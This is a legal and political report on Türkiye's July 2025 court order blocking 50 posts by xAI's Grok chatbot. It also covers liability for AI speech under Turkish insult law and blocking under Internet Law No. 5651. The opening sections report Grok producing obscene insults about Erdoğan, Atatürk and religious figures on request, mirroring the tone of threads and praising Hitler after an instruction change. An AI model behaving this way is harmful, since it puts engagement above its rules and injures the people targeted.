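# Türkiye's July 2025 court order blocking posts by the Grok chatbot

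## What Grok wrote and what the Ankara court ordered

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered the blocking of 50 posts on the social network X by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had been answering users in Turkish with obscenities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious figures, and prosecutors treated the replies as possible crimes. X deleted some of the posts and hid the others from users in Türkiye. The chatbot stayed available there, although many news outlets reported that Türkiye had banned it.

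### The account and the service

xAI released Grok in November 2023. (The company became a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX in February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXSI.) On X, a user types "@grok" in a post and the chatbot answers with a post of its own, which anybody can read. xAI lists fact-checking, news updates and humor among the usual reasons people do this. The profile that publishes these answers is the Grok account. The same chatbot also talks to people privately, in a chat window inside X, in an app and on a website, and all of that together is the Grok service. In July 2025 free users could still call on the account in a thread. Since March 2026 only paying subscribers can, according to Newser's *Musk's New Grok Move Is a 'Sign of Desperation'* (2026).

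The effect of a blocking order depends on whether it covers single posts, the Grok account or the whole service. If a court lists single posts, those replies disappear but the account continues to answer users. If it names the account and X complies, users in Türkiye lose every public reply, past and future, but can still chat with Grok in private, as the Turkish news site Bianet explained in *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. A block on the service would have to cover the website, the app and the chat window inside X. In July, Bianet said it was unclear whether anyone could block the chat window without disrupting X as a whole.

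### Sixteen hours of bad instructions

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend the company rewrote part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every question. In the new text, as PolitiFact quotes it, xAI told Grok to treat "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media" as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) mentions in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that Grok had to be able to substantiate such claims. At that point users were complaining about the chatbot's politics, and nobody in that report mentions swearing.

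Turkish users then found that Grok would swear on request. When asked for profanity about politicians and social media personalities, it produced explicit messages about them and about their mothers and wives, according to Bianet's *Turkish prosecutors investigate X's Grok AI after offensive content targeting Erdoğan, Atatürk*, which drew on the pro-government outlets A Haber and Haber 7. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025) reported that Erdoğan's late mother was among the targets. A report by the state news agency Anadolu, carried by Yeni Şafak as *Türkiye launches investigation into offensive posts by Grok AI* (2025), dated the posts to Tuesday 8 July "in particular". On the same day, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler in English and calling itself "MechaHitler", an episode covered in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started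 calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Descriptions of the Turkish replies differ. The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish rights group whose EngelliWeb project records blocking orders, refers to "certain satirical and critical posts" in its *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*. İFÖD campaigns against such orders and A Haber supports the government, so each had reason to choose wording that suited its position. Both descriptions could also be right, since the 50 posts could include both satire and plain obscenity.

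xAI gave its explanation late on Friday 11 July. The company did not blame the weekend's rewrite of the system prompt, nor the underlying language model. It blamed a software update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which was 9 a.m. on 8 July in Türkiye. The update accidentally attached a set of old, discarded instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving. By removing instructions one at a time and rerunning the system, engineers traced the damage to three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to pick up the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and reflect them. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The combined effect, xAI wrote, was that Grok put engaging the user ahead of its other rules and reinforced whatever leaning a thread already had,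 hate speech included. Musk had offered a shorter diagnosis on 9 July, which Engadget quotes in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025): the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI was explaining the extremist replies and did not mention Türkiye. Still, the mechanism fits the Turkish case at least as well. A chatbot under orders to mirror the tone of whoever is addressing it will return an obscene request with an obscene answer, and the hours match Anadolu's Tuesday. Two reservations apply. The explanation comes from the party at fault, and it puts the blame on a stray piece of code rather than on the lines that xAI had added on purpose a day or two earlier, which pushed in much the same direction. And some reports give another cause altogether: Bianet and others wrote that the update had relaxed Grok's "safety filters". xAI's account contains no change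 to any filter, only to instructions, and the reports of relaxed filters do not identify which ones.

xAI switched the public replies off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, or 1:13 a.m. on 9 July in Türkiye. The private chatbot kept working.

### Decision 2025/8170

The Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor's Office opened its investigation without waiting for a complaint. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* that the suspected offences were insulting the president, insulting the memory of Atatürk and publicly denigrating religious values. Gönenç Gürkaynak, one of X's lawyers in Türkiye, confirmed the investigation in a post that Al-Monitor quoted in *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content*. The prosecutors also asked for a block under the internet law, citing a threat to public order, and a judge approved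 the request early on Wednesday 9 July.

In decision no. 2025/8170, the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, a single-judge court that rules on investigation measures and blocking requests, ordered the blocking of 50 posts from the Grok account. It cited national security and public order under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Türkiye's internet law, which allows urgent blocking on a short list of grounds. That list does not include insult, the offense prosecutors were investigating.

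The decision number comes from İFÖD, but the other details have additional sources. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* names the same court. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, referred to "some 50 posts" on the day. Transport and Infrastructure Minister Abdulkadir Uraloğlu told reporters that officials had sent X more than 50 takedown requests. The similar figure suggests that he was describing the same list.

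The court sent the order to the Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK), which passes blocking orders on to internet providers and platforms. X then deleted some of the posts and withheld the others, meaning it hid them only from users in Türkiye. Neither İFÖD nor Bianet says how many posts were deleted and how many were withheld. Some of the deletions may not have been a response to the order, because xAI was also removing offensive Grok posts from the platform that same Wednesday over the Hitler scandal.

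xAI had silenced the account at 1:13 a.m. Turkish time, and a ruling "early on Wednesday" most likely came some hours later. If so, Grok had already stopped swearing at people, and the judge was ruling on posts left over from one day. Anyone in Türkiye who got no answer from @grok that morning had therefore run into xAI's own shutdown, which was easy to mistake for a ban.

### How 50 posts became a nationwide ban

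The prosecutor's office was partly to blame for the confusion over what the court had blocked. In the statement that Bianet translated, the office announced that it had "applied to the penal court for an access ban" and that the court had agreed, but it did not specify what the ban covered. Turkish law uses the same term for blocking one web address, one account or an entire site, so readers could not tell whether the ban applied to 50 posts or the whole chatbot.

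News agencies reported that the court had blocked Grok as a whole. An early Reuters story was headlined *Turkey blocks X's Grok chatbot for alleged insults to Erdogan*. Its syndicated text, available in NDTV's *X's Grog Chatbot Blocked In Turkey After Responses Insulted Erdogan*, said the court had blocked "access to Grok" and called this the country's "first such ban on access to an AI tool". Reuters soon corrected this, but the early copies stayed online. The fuller version, *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*, said the court had blocked "some content" and described the ban as one on content from an AI tool. An Associated Press story, republished as Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, also said a court had ordered "a ban on Grok".

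Smaller outlets went further. Gülen (2025) wrote of a "nationwide block on access" in *Türkiye blocks Grok nationwide over alleged insults*. Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot for 'Insulting' President Erdoğan* dated the ruling to Thursday, a day late, and the start of the investigation to Monday night, before the faulty update had gone live. Bianet's July report announced a "nationwide access ban" in its first sentence but noted a few paragraphs later that Grok was still accessible in Türkiye. Bianet took this to mean that the order had not yet been enforced, but the simpler explanation is that the order had never covered the chatbot. Global Voices also found Grok accessible when it wrote about the case the following week.

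In September 2025 Turkish authorities ordered a block on the whole Grok account. Bianet's report on that order described two rulings from July, a ban on Grok that was never implemented and "a separate ruling" on the 50 posts. If that is right, the "nationwide ban" stories were true after all, and X ignored the ban.

The evidence is against the broader first order that Bianet reported. Bianet gives no court, date or number for it, though all three are known for the decision on the posts. İFÖD, which tracks such orders and would have good reason to publicize a broader one, records only decision 2025/8170 in July and the account order in September. Two other September reports, *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) and Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns*, mention only a July order against some of Grok's posts. Uraloğlu,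 who had no motive to play the measure down, said on 9 July that there was no restriction on Grok itself. Bianet probably counted its own July story and the real decision as two events.

Hürriyet Daily News wrote that the prosecutors had asked for a block on specific "posts and accounts" linked to Grok, and Anadolu reported restrictions on accounts as well as posts. No record has turned up, however, of a July order against Grok's own account or the service. The prosecutors may have asked for more than the court granted, or the phrase may be official boilerplate. It is unclear which without the text of their application.

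### The minister's threats and xAI's reply

Within hours, the broadcaster NTV quoted Uraloğlu as saying that Türkiye had not imposed a total ban on Grok but would do so if necessary. The remark became the headline of Middle East Online's *Turkey threatens full access ban on X's Grok* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Turkey Slams Musk's X Over Profanity in Latest Challenge to Grok* (2025) reports that he went further in comments to Bloomberg, saying Türkiye would ban X itself "if necessary" unless steps were taken to prevent such content.

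"Artificial intelligence is software," he told reporters in Ankara, according to Daily Sabah. He said that it improves itself but stays within the limits its makers set, so it was unacceptable for it to insult people on request. Reuters reported that he planned to discuss the matter with X, but Daily Sabah reported that officials had already met X's representatives and asked them to remove some of the content. He did not say when they met. He carried out neither threat that month.

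The company never answered him in public. Early on Wednesday the Grok account posted a short statement saying the company was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Several outlets attributed the statement to Grok, but CBS News correctly attributed it to xAI. The wording suits the Hitler replies better than the Turkish ones, and the statement does not mention Türkiye, the court or Erdoğan. Reuters could not reach X or Musk for comment on the ruling, and Al-Monitor could not reach X's office in Türkiye or BTK by phone. Daily Sabah quoted one of Musk's posts from that Wednesday: "Never a dull moment on this platform." By then Poland was preparing a complaint to the European Commission over what Grok had written about its politicians.

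## Insult offences and responsibility for a chatbot's words

All three offences in the Ankara investigation can carry a prison sentence, and each requires a person who intended to commit it. It is not obvious who that person is when a chatbot wrote the words at a user's request.

### The three offences

Article 125 of the Penal Code defines ordinary insult as attributing to someone a concrete act or fact that could hurt their honor, dignity or reputation, or swearing at them (Mevzuat Bilgi Sistemi, *Türk Ceza Kanunu*, 2004). The penalty is three months to two years in prison or a fine, increased by a sixth if the insult was public. Prosecutors need a complaint from the victim unless the victim is an official insulted over official duties.

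Article 299 covers the same conduct when the victim is the president. The penalty rises to between one and four years in prison, with no option of a fine. Prosecutors need no complaint, but they need the justice minister's permission to take the case to trial. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* gives four years as the maximum for the offences in the Grok case. The extra sixth for a public insult would raise that to four years and eight months.

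The *Law Concerning Crimes Committed Against Atatürk* (1951), Law No. 5816, punishes publicly insulting or cursing Atatürk's memory with one to three years in prison. The sentence rises by half if the offender acts in a public place, in a group or through the press. Anyone who encourages others to commit the offence faces the same punishment. The Penal Code's rule for other dead people is milder. It carries the same range of penalties as ordinary insult, and prosecution requires a complaint from close relatives. Grok's reported abuse of Erdoğan's late mother would come under that rule, but prosecutors did not list it.

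Denigrating religious values, under Article 216/3, carries six months to one year in prison. The campaign site End Blasphemy Laws translates the conduct as openly disrespecting "the religious belief of a group", but the Turkish verb is closer to "denigrate". Unlike the other two offences, this one requires that the act be capable of disturbing the public peace. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* named the Prophet Muhammad among Grok's targets, but an obscene remark about him is not enough by itself for a conviction. Prosecutors used the same provision against the pianist Fazıl Say in 2013.

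Criticism is legal in principle. The code explicitly exempts opinions expressed as criticism from Article 216. It has no such exemption for Article 299, so judges have to rely on the definition of insult to distinguish it from criticism. Calling a president's economic policy a disaster is legal criticism, while obscenities about his mother are insults. Most of the difficult cases involve satire, which can be both rude and critical.

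### The dignity of the office

The argument for giving a president more protection from insult than other people is that he represents the state. The code therefore lists Article 299 under offences against the symbols of sovereignty and the reputation of state organs, separately from ordinary insult. On this view, an obscenity about the president degrades an office that belongs to the whole country, including the people who voted against him.

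In March 2016 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended repealing Article 299 and relying on the general provision on insult, Article 125. Bekir Bozdağ, then justice minister, called its report "unacceptable" and said it apparently aimed to bring the presidency into disrepute, according to Daily Sabah's *Bozdağ rebukes Venice Commission's report on presidency* (2016). This defence of the presidency does not explain why Article 125 would protect it too little. According to its *Opinion on the Suspension of the Second Paragraph of Article 83*, the commission had also found that several articles, including 216 and 299, carried excessive sanctions and that Turkish authorities applied them too widely.

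The European Court of Human Rights, in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), took up the dignity argument directly. Şorli had shared two Facebook posts containing a caricature and a photograph of the president, with satirical and critical comments. He spent time in custody and pre-trial detention, and a court then sentenced him to 11 months and 20 days, suspended for five years. (One year, the minimum, plus a sixth for publicity and less a sixth for discretionary mitigation, comes to exactly that.)

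The judges accepted that the conviction had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and that the authorities may protect people who represent state institutions. But they held that a special law giving the head of state more protection than anyone else was not in keeping with the spirit of the European Convention. They also said that the authorities should show restraint in prosecuting because state institutions hold a dominant position, and that even a suspended sentence discourages people from speaking on public matters. They unanimously found a violation of freedom of expression, awarded Şorli €7,500 and indicated that Türkiye should bring Article 299 into line with the Convention. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Republic of Türkiye* reports that the court found violations in four more cases of this kind on 8 October 2024. In July 2025, Ankara's prosecutors were investigating the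 same offence.

How much of this would help in the Grok case depends on who the defendant is. A Turkish user convicted under Article 299 for prompting an insult could rely on the objection in *Şorli* to the special status, whatever the words were. The rest of the reasoning would help less, because the judges in *Özlü*, one of the 2024 cases, stressed that the posts were not gratuitously offensive, and that would be hard to argue for explicit messages about somebody's mother. A conviction for ordinary insult would be harder to challenge. Grok itself could not claim any of these protections. As the Polish digitization minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said that week, in remarks Daily Sabah carried, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence."

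### Why Grok cannot be the offender

The Penal Code's general rules, which also govern Law No. 5816, lead to the difficulty in four steps.

1. A crime requires intent. Article 21 defines this as knowingly and willingly carrying out the elements of the offence. Carelessness is punishable only where a statute expressly provides for it, and the insult provisions do not.
2. Responsibility is personal. Under Article 20 nobody answers for another's act, and courts cannot punish companies, though they can impose certain security measures on them.
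3. Grok is not a person, either human or legal.
4. Judges cannot close the gap by analogy, because Article 2 forbids it in criminal law.

So there was a crime only if a person intentionally used Grok to commit the insult. The prosecutors passed over this when they referred in their announcement to "Grok's offensive statements". X's lawyer, Gürkaynak, did much the same when he said he could never have predicted Grok facing "direct criminal prosecution", since Grok could not be prosecuted.

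Yurtsever (2025) writes in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* that, without AI-specific rules, responsibility tends to be worked out through analogies with the user's prompting, the developer's design choices and the platform's publishing and moderation. This may accurately describe how lawyers think about the problem, and the approach may even work in a civil suit. In a criminal court, however, it conflicts with Article 2, and the conduct of the user, developer or platform has to fit the existing offence as written.

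### The user who asks

One user might tag @grok and ask for the filthiest possible message about the president. Another might ask only what year he was first elected, in a thread where people are already swearing. Both could get an obscene public reply under the tone-matching instructions that xAI blamed for the July episode.

The first user is the strongest candidate for a conviction. He deliberately asked for an insult, knowing the answer would be public, though he did not choose the exact words. Incitement and aiding fit his case poorly because both require someone else to have committed an intentional unlawful act, and Grok has no intent. The code also has a rule for people who use "another" as an instrument, with a heavier penalty if that other lacks the capacity for guilt. But both this rule and the ban on encouraging "others" in Law No. 5816 seem to refer to humans. Prosecutors would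 do better to treat Grok as a tool, like a printer, and the user as the direct author of the insult.

A defence lawyer would answer that a printer reproduces what its owner wrote, whereas this user wrote only a request. That argument has some merit. Anadolu Agency's *Dosya* (2026), a collection of Grok coverage, notes that the chatbot had avoided swearing before the update. Grok would probably have refused the same request a few days earlier, so whether the user completed a crime depended partly on settings he knew nothing about. Still, the argument that the chatbot was his tool seems stronger, because he asked for an insult and got one.

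The user who asked about the election has committed no offence, because she neither wanted an insult nor had reason to expect one. An intermediate case is a user who has watched Grok swear at politicians all afternoon and then asks, in neutral terms, what it thinks of Erdoğan. Turkish law calls this possible intent, where a person foresees that the elements of a crime may occur and goes ahead anyway. Possible intent reduces the sentence by a third to a half, but it would be difficult to prove from a one-line prompt.

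### xAI, X or nobody

Uraloğlu's remark that software stays within its makers' limits suggests that the developer is responsible. The remark is right about control, and the July episode supports it, since Grok's replies changed when xAI changed its instructions. Legal 500's *Turkiye Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that causation, foreseeability and fault become hard to assess when a self-learning system changes its behavior after release, but by xAI's own account that was not the problem in this case.

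But a developer's control over a chatbot does not establish intent to insult. The developer writes general instructions, and the model composes replies that nobody at the company reads before they appear. Permitting a range of outputs does not mean intending each of them. If the faulty instructions went live by accident, as xAI said, prosecutors could allege negligence at most, and there is no offence of negligent insult. If they doubted the accident, they would have to find a particular employee who foresaw insults to the president, Atatürk or Islam and accepted them. The case would be stronger for any period in which staff knew about the Turkish replies and left the account running, but nobody has shown when they found out. Uraloğlu also complained that Grok insulted people "upon request", which again raises the question of the user's responsibility.

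Distance is a limited legal obstacle to prosecution, because Article 8 of the Penal Code counts an offence as committed in Türkiye if its result occurs there, and users in Türkiye read the posts. Bringing an engineer from California to court in Ankara would still be difficult in practice.

The argument for holding X responsible is stronger if X is compared to a newspaper, but the Press Law does not cover it. Yenidünya and Alşahin (2007) explain in *Bireyin Şerefine Karşı Suçlar* that Article 11 of that law makes the author responsible for an insult in print. In periodicals, responsibility can pass to the editor if the author is unknown, lacked criminal capacity, or is abroad and out of reach. A chatbot fairly closely resembles an author without criminal capacity. But X is not a periodical and has no editor who approves Grok's posts, and extending the Press Law to it would be an analogy prohibited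 by Article 2 of the Penal Code. Even if the Press Law did apply, X could not receive a criminal sentence because it is a company.

So probably no one is criminally responsible for the obscene answer to the neutral question. That may not satisfy the person insulted, but it is not unique to AI, since a person who insults someone unintentionally has not committed this crime either.

### A block without a culprit

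A judge can order access blocked without a defendant or a finding about anyone's state of mind. The content only has to fall within the internet law's grounds for blocking. As Yurtsever points out, the authorities also do not need to locate developers, find local assets or collect fines from a foreign company. This makes blocking the natural remedy when a chatbot's maker is abroad. The July order therefore settled nothing about liability, and a judge could approve it without deciding whether any of the 50 replies was a criminal insult.

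The criminal investigation might have produced that decision. Neither an indictment nor a decision to drop the case has become public. Anadolu's collection, dated 19 August 2026, mentions the investigation but no charges. Most of its stories are from July 2025, though, so the lack of a reported result is weak evidence that there was none. The limitation period for offences this serious is eight years, which would allow prosecutors to keep the file open until July 2033.

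### The 2025 bills

A bill in parliament would define an offender in some of the cases that now lack one. Bill no. 2/3358 has 11 articles and reached parliament on 7 November 2025, according to Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*. It may be older, because Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim's *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025) reported in September that Halil Öztürk, a deputy of the nationalist MHP, had submitted an AI bill, probably the same one.

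The draft law's central clause would make any user who directs an AI system to commit a crime under the Penal Code the perpetrator of that crime. If the way a developer designed or trained the system made the offence possible, the developer's penalty would increase by half. Yalçın (2025), in *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems In Türkiye*, finds it odd that such a general clause would be a subcategory of insult. Moroğlu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments to Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the clause would go into Article 125.

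In the example above, the user who asked for filth would be guilty and the one who asked about the election would not. The present law leads to roughly the same result, though less easily. The developer's position would be much less clear, because the clause increases a penalty without defining what conduct makes a developer liable or whether intent is necessary. The clause also refers to crimes under the Penal Code, so it seems not to cover insults to Atatürk, which are in a separate law.

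The bill would also make social networks on which an AI system operates liable under the Penal Code when certain listed crimes occur, and it would add insult to the list. It does not reconcile this with the rule that courts cannot punish companies. Content providers and AI developers would share responsibility for removing and blocking AI output within six hours when it violates personal rights, endangers public security or is a deepfake. Yalçın notes that the bill does not define "AI system developers".

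Another bill followed on 5 December 2025. It would create a duty to label AI-generated content, with one to three years in prison for content providers who ignore it, according to *Türkiye's parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content* by Babalioglu, Celik and Bahar. The bill has little bearing on Grok's insults because it is aimed at fake material that passes as real, and everyone who read the July replies could see that they came from a chatbot.

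Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* lists bill 2/3358 as under deliberation and records no step after its introduction. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye* describes the labelling bill only as submitted. Article 125 of the Penal Code, as it stood on 20 May 2026, still did not mention AI.

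## Blocking under Internet Law No. 5651 and Türkiye's record

The Ankara court could issue its order without identifying an offender, but it needed a legal ground, and Article 8/A of Law No. 5651 does not list insult as one. Parliament added the article in March 2015 to replace a power to block content for national security and public order, which the Constitutional Court had struck down less than six months earlier. Judges have since used Article 8/A against news sites, an encyclopedia, a gaming platform and, a week after the Grok order, two fortune-telling apps.

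### Two routes to a block

The grounds in Article 8/A are the protection of life and property, national security and public order, the prevention of crime, and public health, as Kaya translates them in *The Turkish Internet Law*. A judge can order a block directly on any of these. The president and the ministries have a route of their own for cases where they consider delay harmful:

1. The president or a ministry asks the head of BTK to block something. Ministries cannot rely on the protection of life and property.
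2. If BTK's head agrees, BTK notifies the internet providers and the platform, and they have four hours to comply.
3. BTK's head must submit the decision to a criminal judgeship of peace within 24 hours.
4. The judge has 48 hours to rule. Without a ruling, the block lapses.

A block can therefore last about three days before any judge has approved it.

Prosecutors sent the Grok request directly to the judge, so the 24-hour and 48-hour limits did not apply, though the four-hour limit did. İFÖD attributes the 552 decisions by judgeships in Ankara and its Gölbaşı district, 31 percent of the total for 2015–2025, to requests from the executive. The Grok order was an Ankara decision made without such a request, so İFÖD's figure for the executive's share is probably somewhat too high.

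On either route, the order should cover only the offending address. A judge may block a whole site only if blocking the single address is technically impossible or would not stop the violation. In December 2025 an Istanbul judgeship blocked all of Armut.com, a marketplace for services, over one unauthorised ambulance advertisement. It lifted the block five days later, after an objection, because a narrower block had been possible.

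Only X can hide a single post on its site. Traffic to the site is encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is visiting X but not which post the customer is reading. If X refuses to hide a post, the exception for technical impossibility can apply, and a dispute over 50 posts could lead to a block on the entire platform. Uraloğlu's threat to ban X therefore had some basis in the law.

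Küstür (2026), in *BTK’nın internet yetkileri SGB’ye geçti*, reports that Law No. 7590 transferred BTK's powers under Law No. 5651 to the Cybersecurity Presidency on 31 July 2026. That agency, founded in January 2025, is attached to the president's office, so on the executive route the president can now send a request to a body that answers to him.

### Insult without Article 9

Until October 2024, a politician who felt insulted online would normally have used Article 9 of the same law, which protected personality rights, including reputation. The Constitutional Court annulled the article on 11 October 2023, with effect from 10 October 2024. According to İFÖD's *URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access under Article 9/A*, the court found that the article was disproportionate and too uncertain, gave content owners no chance to defend themselves and had too few safeguards against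 arbitrary decisions.

This left prosecutors with few options in July 2025. Article 9/A covers only the privacy of private life. Article 8 covers a closed list of offences, such as obscenity and illegal gambling. The list includes crimes against Atatürk, so a judge could have blocked the replies about him under Article 8, but it does not include insulting the president or denigrating religious values. Article 8/A was the only remaining provision that could plausibly be read broadly enough to cover the other replies, which probably explains why prosecutors who were investigating insults relied on public order.

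A block under Article 8 ends automatically if prosecutors drop the case or the defendant is acquitted. The court blocked the 50 posts under Article 8/A, which has no such rule, so they can stay blocked even if the criminal investigation leads to no conviction.

İFÖD argues that after the annulment, reputation complaints in general were brought under Article 8/A. Its clearest example is an August 2025 decision in Edirne to block 327 web addresses about Yaşam Ayavefe, a businessman whom press reports had linked to illegal gambling. The request expressly invoked personality rights and private life, but the judge granted it under Article 8/A. The blocked addresses included media freedom alerts by the Council of Europe. Later that month, an Istanbul judgeship cited national security when it blocked reports that Erdoğan and his son Bilal had withdrawn a lawyer's power of attorney.

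Judges had treated the two articles as interchangeable for years before the annulment, though. Between 2020 and 2024 the gendarmerie, a police force under the Interior Ministry, regularly requested blocks on security grounds, and judges granted most of them under Article 9. İFÖD examined 339 of these decisions.

### The Constitutional Court's test

In its *BirGün* judgment of May 2019, on a complaint by the newspaper of that name, the Constitutional Court limited Article 8/A to exceptional cases. İFÖD's summary of that judgment and the ones that followed gives these conditions:

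- The content is a prima facie violation, meaning that its unlawfulness is plain at first sight, and it clearly threatens public order.
- The judge shows a concrete causal link between the content and the danger.
- The block is necessary and proportionate, and the judge gives reasons why a democratic society needs it.

A post urging a crowd to burn down a named building would meet the first condition, but a report accusing a minister of taking bribes would not, because someone would have to establish the facts first.

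The court applied this approach to Wikipedia in December 2019 and to the news site Sendika.org in 2020. In *Artı Media* (September 2023), it held that Article 8/A itself was at fault, not only the way judges used it. It found the provision incompatible with legal certainty and proportionality and called on parliament to reform it. Parliament has since amended other parts of Law No. 5651, but the criticised wording remains in Kaya's translation, which includes the May 2026 amendments.

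The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on the substance of Article 8/A. It dismissed complaints about the blocking of Wikipedia (in 2022) and Sendika.org (in 2024) because the Constitutional Court had already found violations and provided redress, so the applicants no longer counted as victims. Two complaints that İFÖD's founders lodged in 2020 were still pending at the end of 2025. In four judgments against Russia, the European Court held that a blocking law lacks adequate safeguards if the owners of the content cannot take part in the proceedings. It might reach the same conclusion about Article 8/A, which also gives them no hearing.

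According to İFÖD, judges did not apply the prima facie test in any of the 1,388 decisions it identified from 2020 to 2025. That is a strong claim, given that İFÖD also says it often cannot obtain the decisions. It acknowledges exceptions to the general lack of reasoning. In September 2025, for example, an Ankara judge blocked 50 profiles that had shared footage of a stabbing, and explained how the violence could harm children's emotional development. Even if İFÖD has missed some careful decisions, the pattern it describes is hard to dismiss, because most of the texts it did obtain repeat the words of the statute and name no specific danger.

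### Would the 50 posts pass?

The Grok order was narrow, whereas other judgeships blocked hundreds of entire X accounts that year. The crudest replies also needed no investigation, since an obscene message about the president's mother is plainly an insult. Blocking them did the public little harm, because users could still criticise Erdoğan in their own words. Prosecutors could also argue for the order on public order grounds by saying that the remarks about Muhammad posed a risk to the public peace, which the offence of denigrating religious values already requires. On 1 July an Istanbul judgeship had used Article 8/A against the satirical magazine LeMan, whose cartoon was under investigation for the same offence.

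But the Constitutional Court requires an obvious threat as well as an obvious insult. An insult injures the person it is aimed at, but it endangers public order only if it is likely to lead to something further, such as violence. There was no known unrest over Grok's replies. The argument about religion also does not justify blocking the replies about Erdoğan.

The case for urgency was also weak. Article 8/A is meant for cases where delay would do harm, but Grok had probably stopped replying in public before the judge ruled. The judge may not have known this. If some of the 50 posts were satirical or critical, as İFÖD says, they would not meet the prima facie condition, and the judge should have separated them from the obscenities.

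The order therefore does fairly well on proportionality but probably fails on the link to public order. *Artı Media* weakens it further, because even a narrow and well-reasoned order would rest on a provision that the Constitutional Court has found defective. Someone would have to challenge the order in court, most obviously X, but no challenge has become public.

### Wikipedia, Roblox and the 2025 protests

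Earlier orders had blocked far more than 50 posts. On 29 April 2017 an Ankara judgeship blocked all of Wikipedia at the request of the Prime Ministry, which accused the site of praising terrorism and threatening public order. Another judge rejected an objection within days, saying only that there was nothing improper in the earlier ruling. The block ended in January 2020, after the Constitutional Court ruled against it.

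Türkiye blocked Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, in 2024 over allegations of child exploitation. Roblox set up a Turkish company with capital of 35 million lira in May 2025 to comply with local law, but the block lasted until June 2026, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026).

In March 2025 the authorities throttled online services instead of blocking them, restricting bandwidth until the services were barely usable. On 19 March, police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and more than 100 other people. From 7 a.m. that day, X, YouTube, Instagram, WhatsApp and several other services slowed sharply across Istanbul for about 42 hours. Article 8/A does not mention throttling. İFÖD's *The Authority to Block Access in Türkiye* describes a separate power, under the telecommunications law, to throttle online services by up to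 95 percent, but only for failings such as an unpaid fine or a missing authorisation, not because of a protest.

After the throttling ended, judges ordered blocks on individual accounts. On 21 March, the Ankara 10th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked 146 accounts in a single decision, including those of student groups, feminist associations and trade unions.

### What the figures show

İFÖD has identified 1,786 decisions under Article 8/A from 2015 to 2025, covering 33,836 addresses. The last two of those years look very different:

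| Article 8/A | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 71 | 179 |
| Judgeships issuing them | 35 | 78 |
| Addresses blocked | 828 | over 6,300 |
| News articles | 127 | 2,118 |
| X accounts | 20 | 995 |
| X posts | 285 | 1,592 |
| YouTube videos | 27 | 706 |

Judges issued more decisions in 2022 (471) than in 2025, and 2024, the year used for comparison, had unusually few. The average decision in 2025 covered about 35 addresses, up from about 12. İFÖD gives two causes for the increase, the annulment of Article 9 and the protests over İmamoğlu's detention. These probably explain different rows of the table, since people protecting their reputation mostly try to block news articles, while the protests account for most of the blocked X accounts.

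The figure of 995 accounts may be too low. İFÖD also counts 985 accounts blocked between 19 March and the end of April. That would leave ten for the rest of the year, but it names more than ten others. İFÖD could not find the decision for 606 of the 985, so the two totals may follow different counting rules.

Article 8/A accounts for only a small part of Turkish blocking. By the end of 2025, 1,505,484 websites and domain names were inaccessible from Türkiye, according to İFÖD's *Conclusion*. Officials had blocked nearly 1.29 million of them by administrative decision under Article 8, which covers a list of content that includes gambling and obscenity. Article 8/A matters more than its share suggests because it is the provision that reaches political speech.

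Nearly all of these numbers come from İFÖD, which campaigns against blocking and fights it in court. Its lawyers have represented news outlets, and its founders are applicants at the European Court of Human Rights. It publishes the court, date and number of many decisions, so others can check them. Its explanations of judges' behavior deserve more caution, particularly when it infers political motives from what they blocked.

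### The autumn of 2026

The pace rose again in September 2026. In three months the authorities targeted at least 4,947 X accounts under Articles 8 and 8/A: 1,270 in September, 867 in October and 2,810 in November. İFÖD's *Üç Ayda On Yılın Toplamı Aşıldı* (2026) compares this with a total of just over 4,800 from 2015 to 2025.

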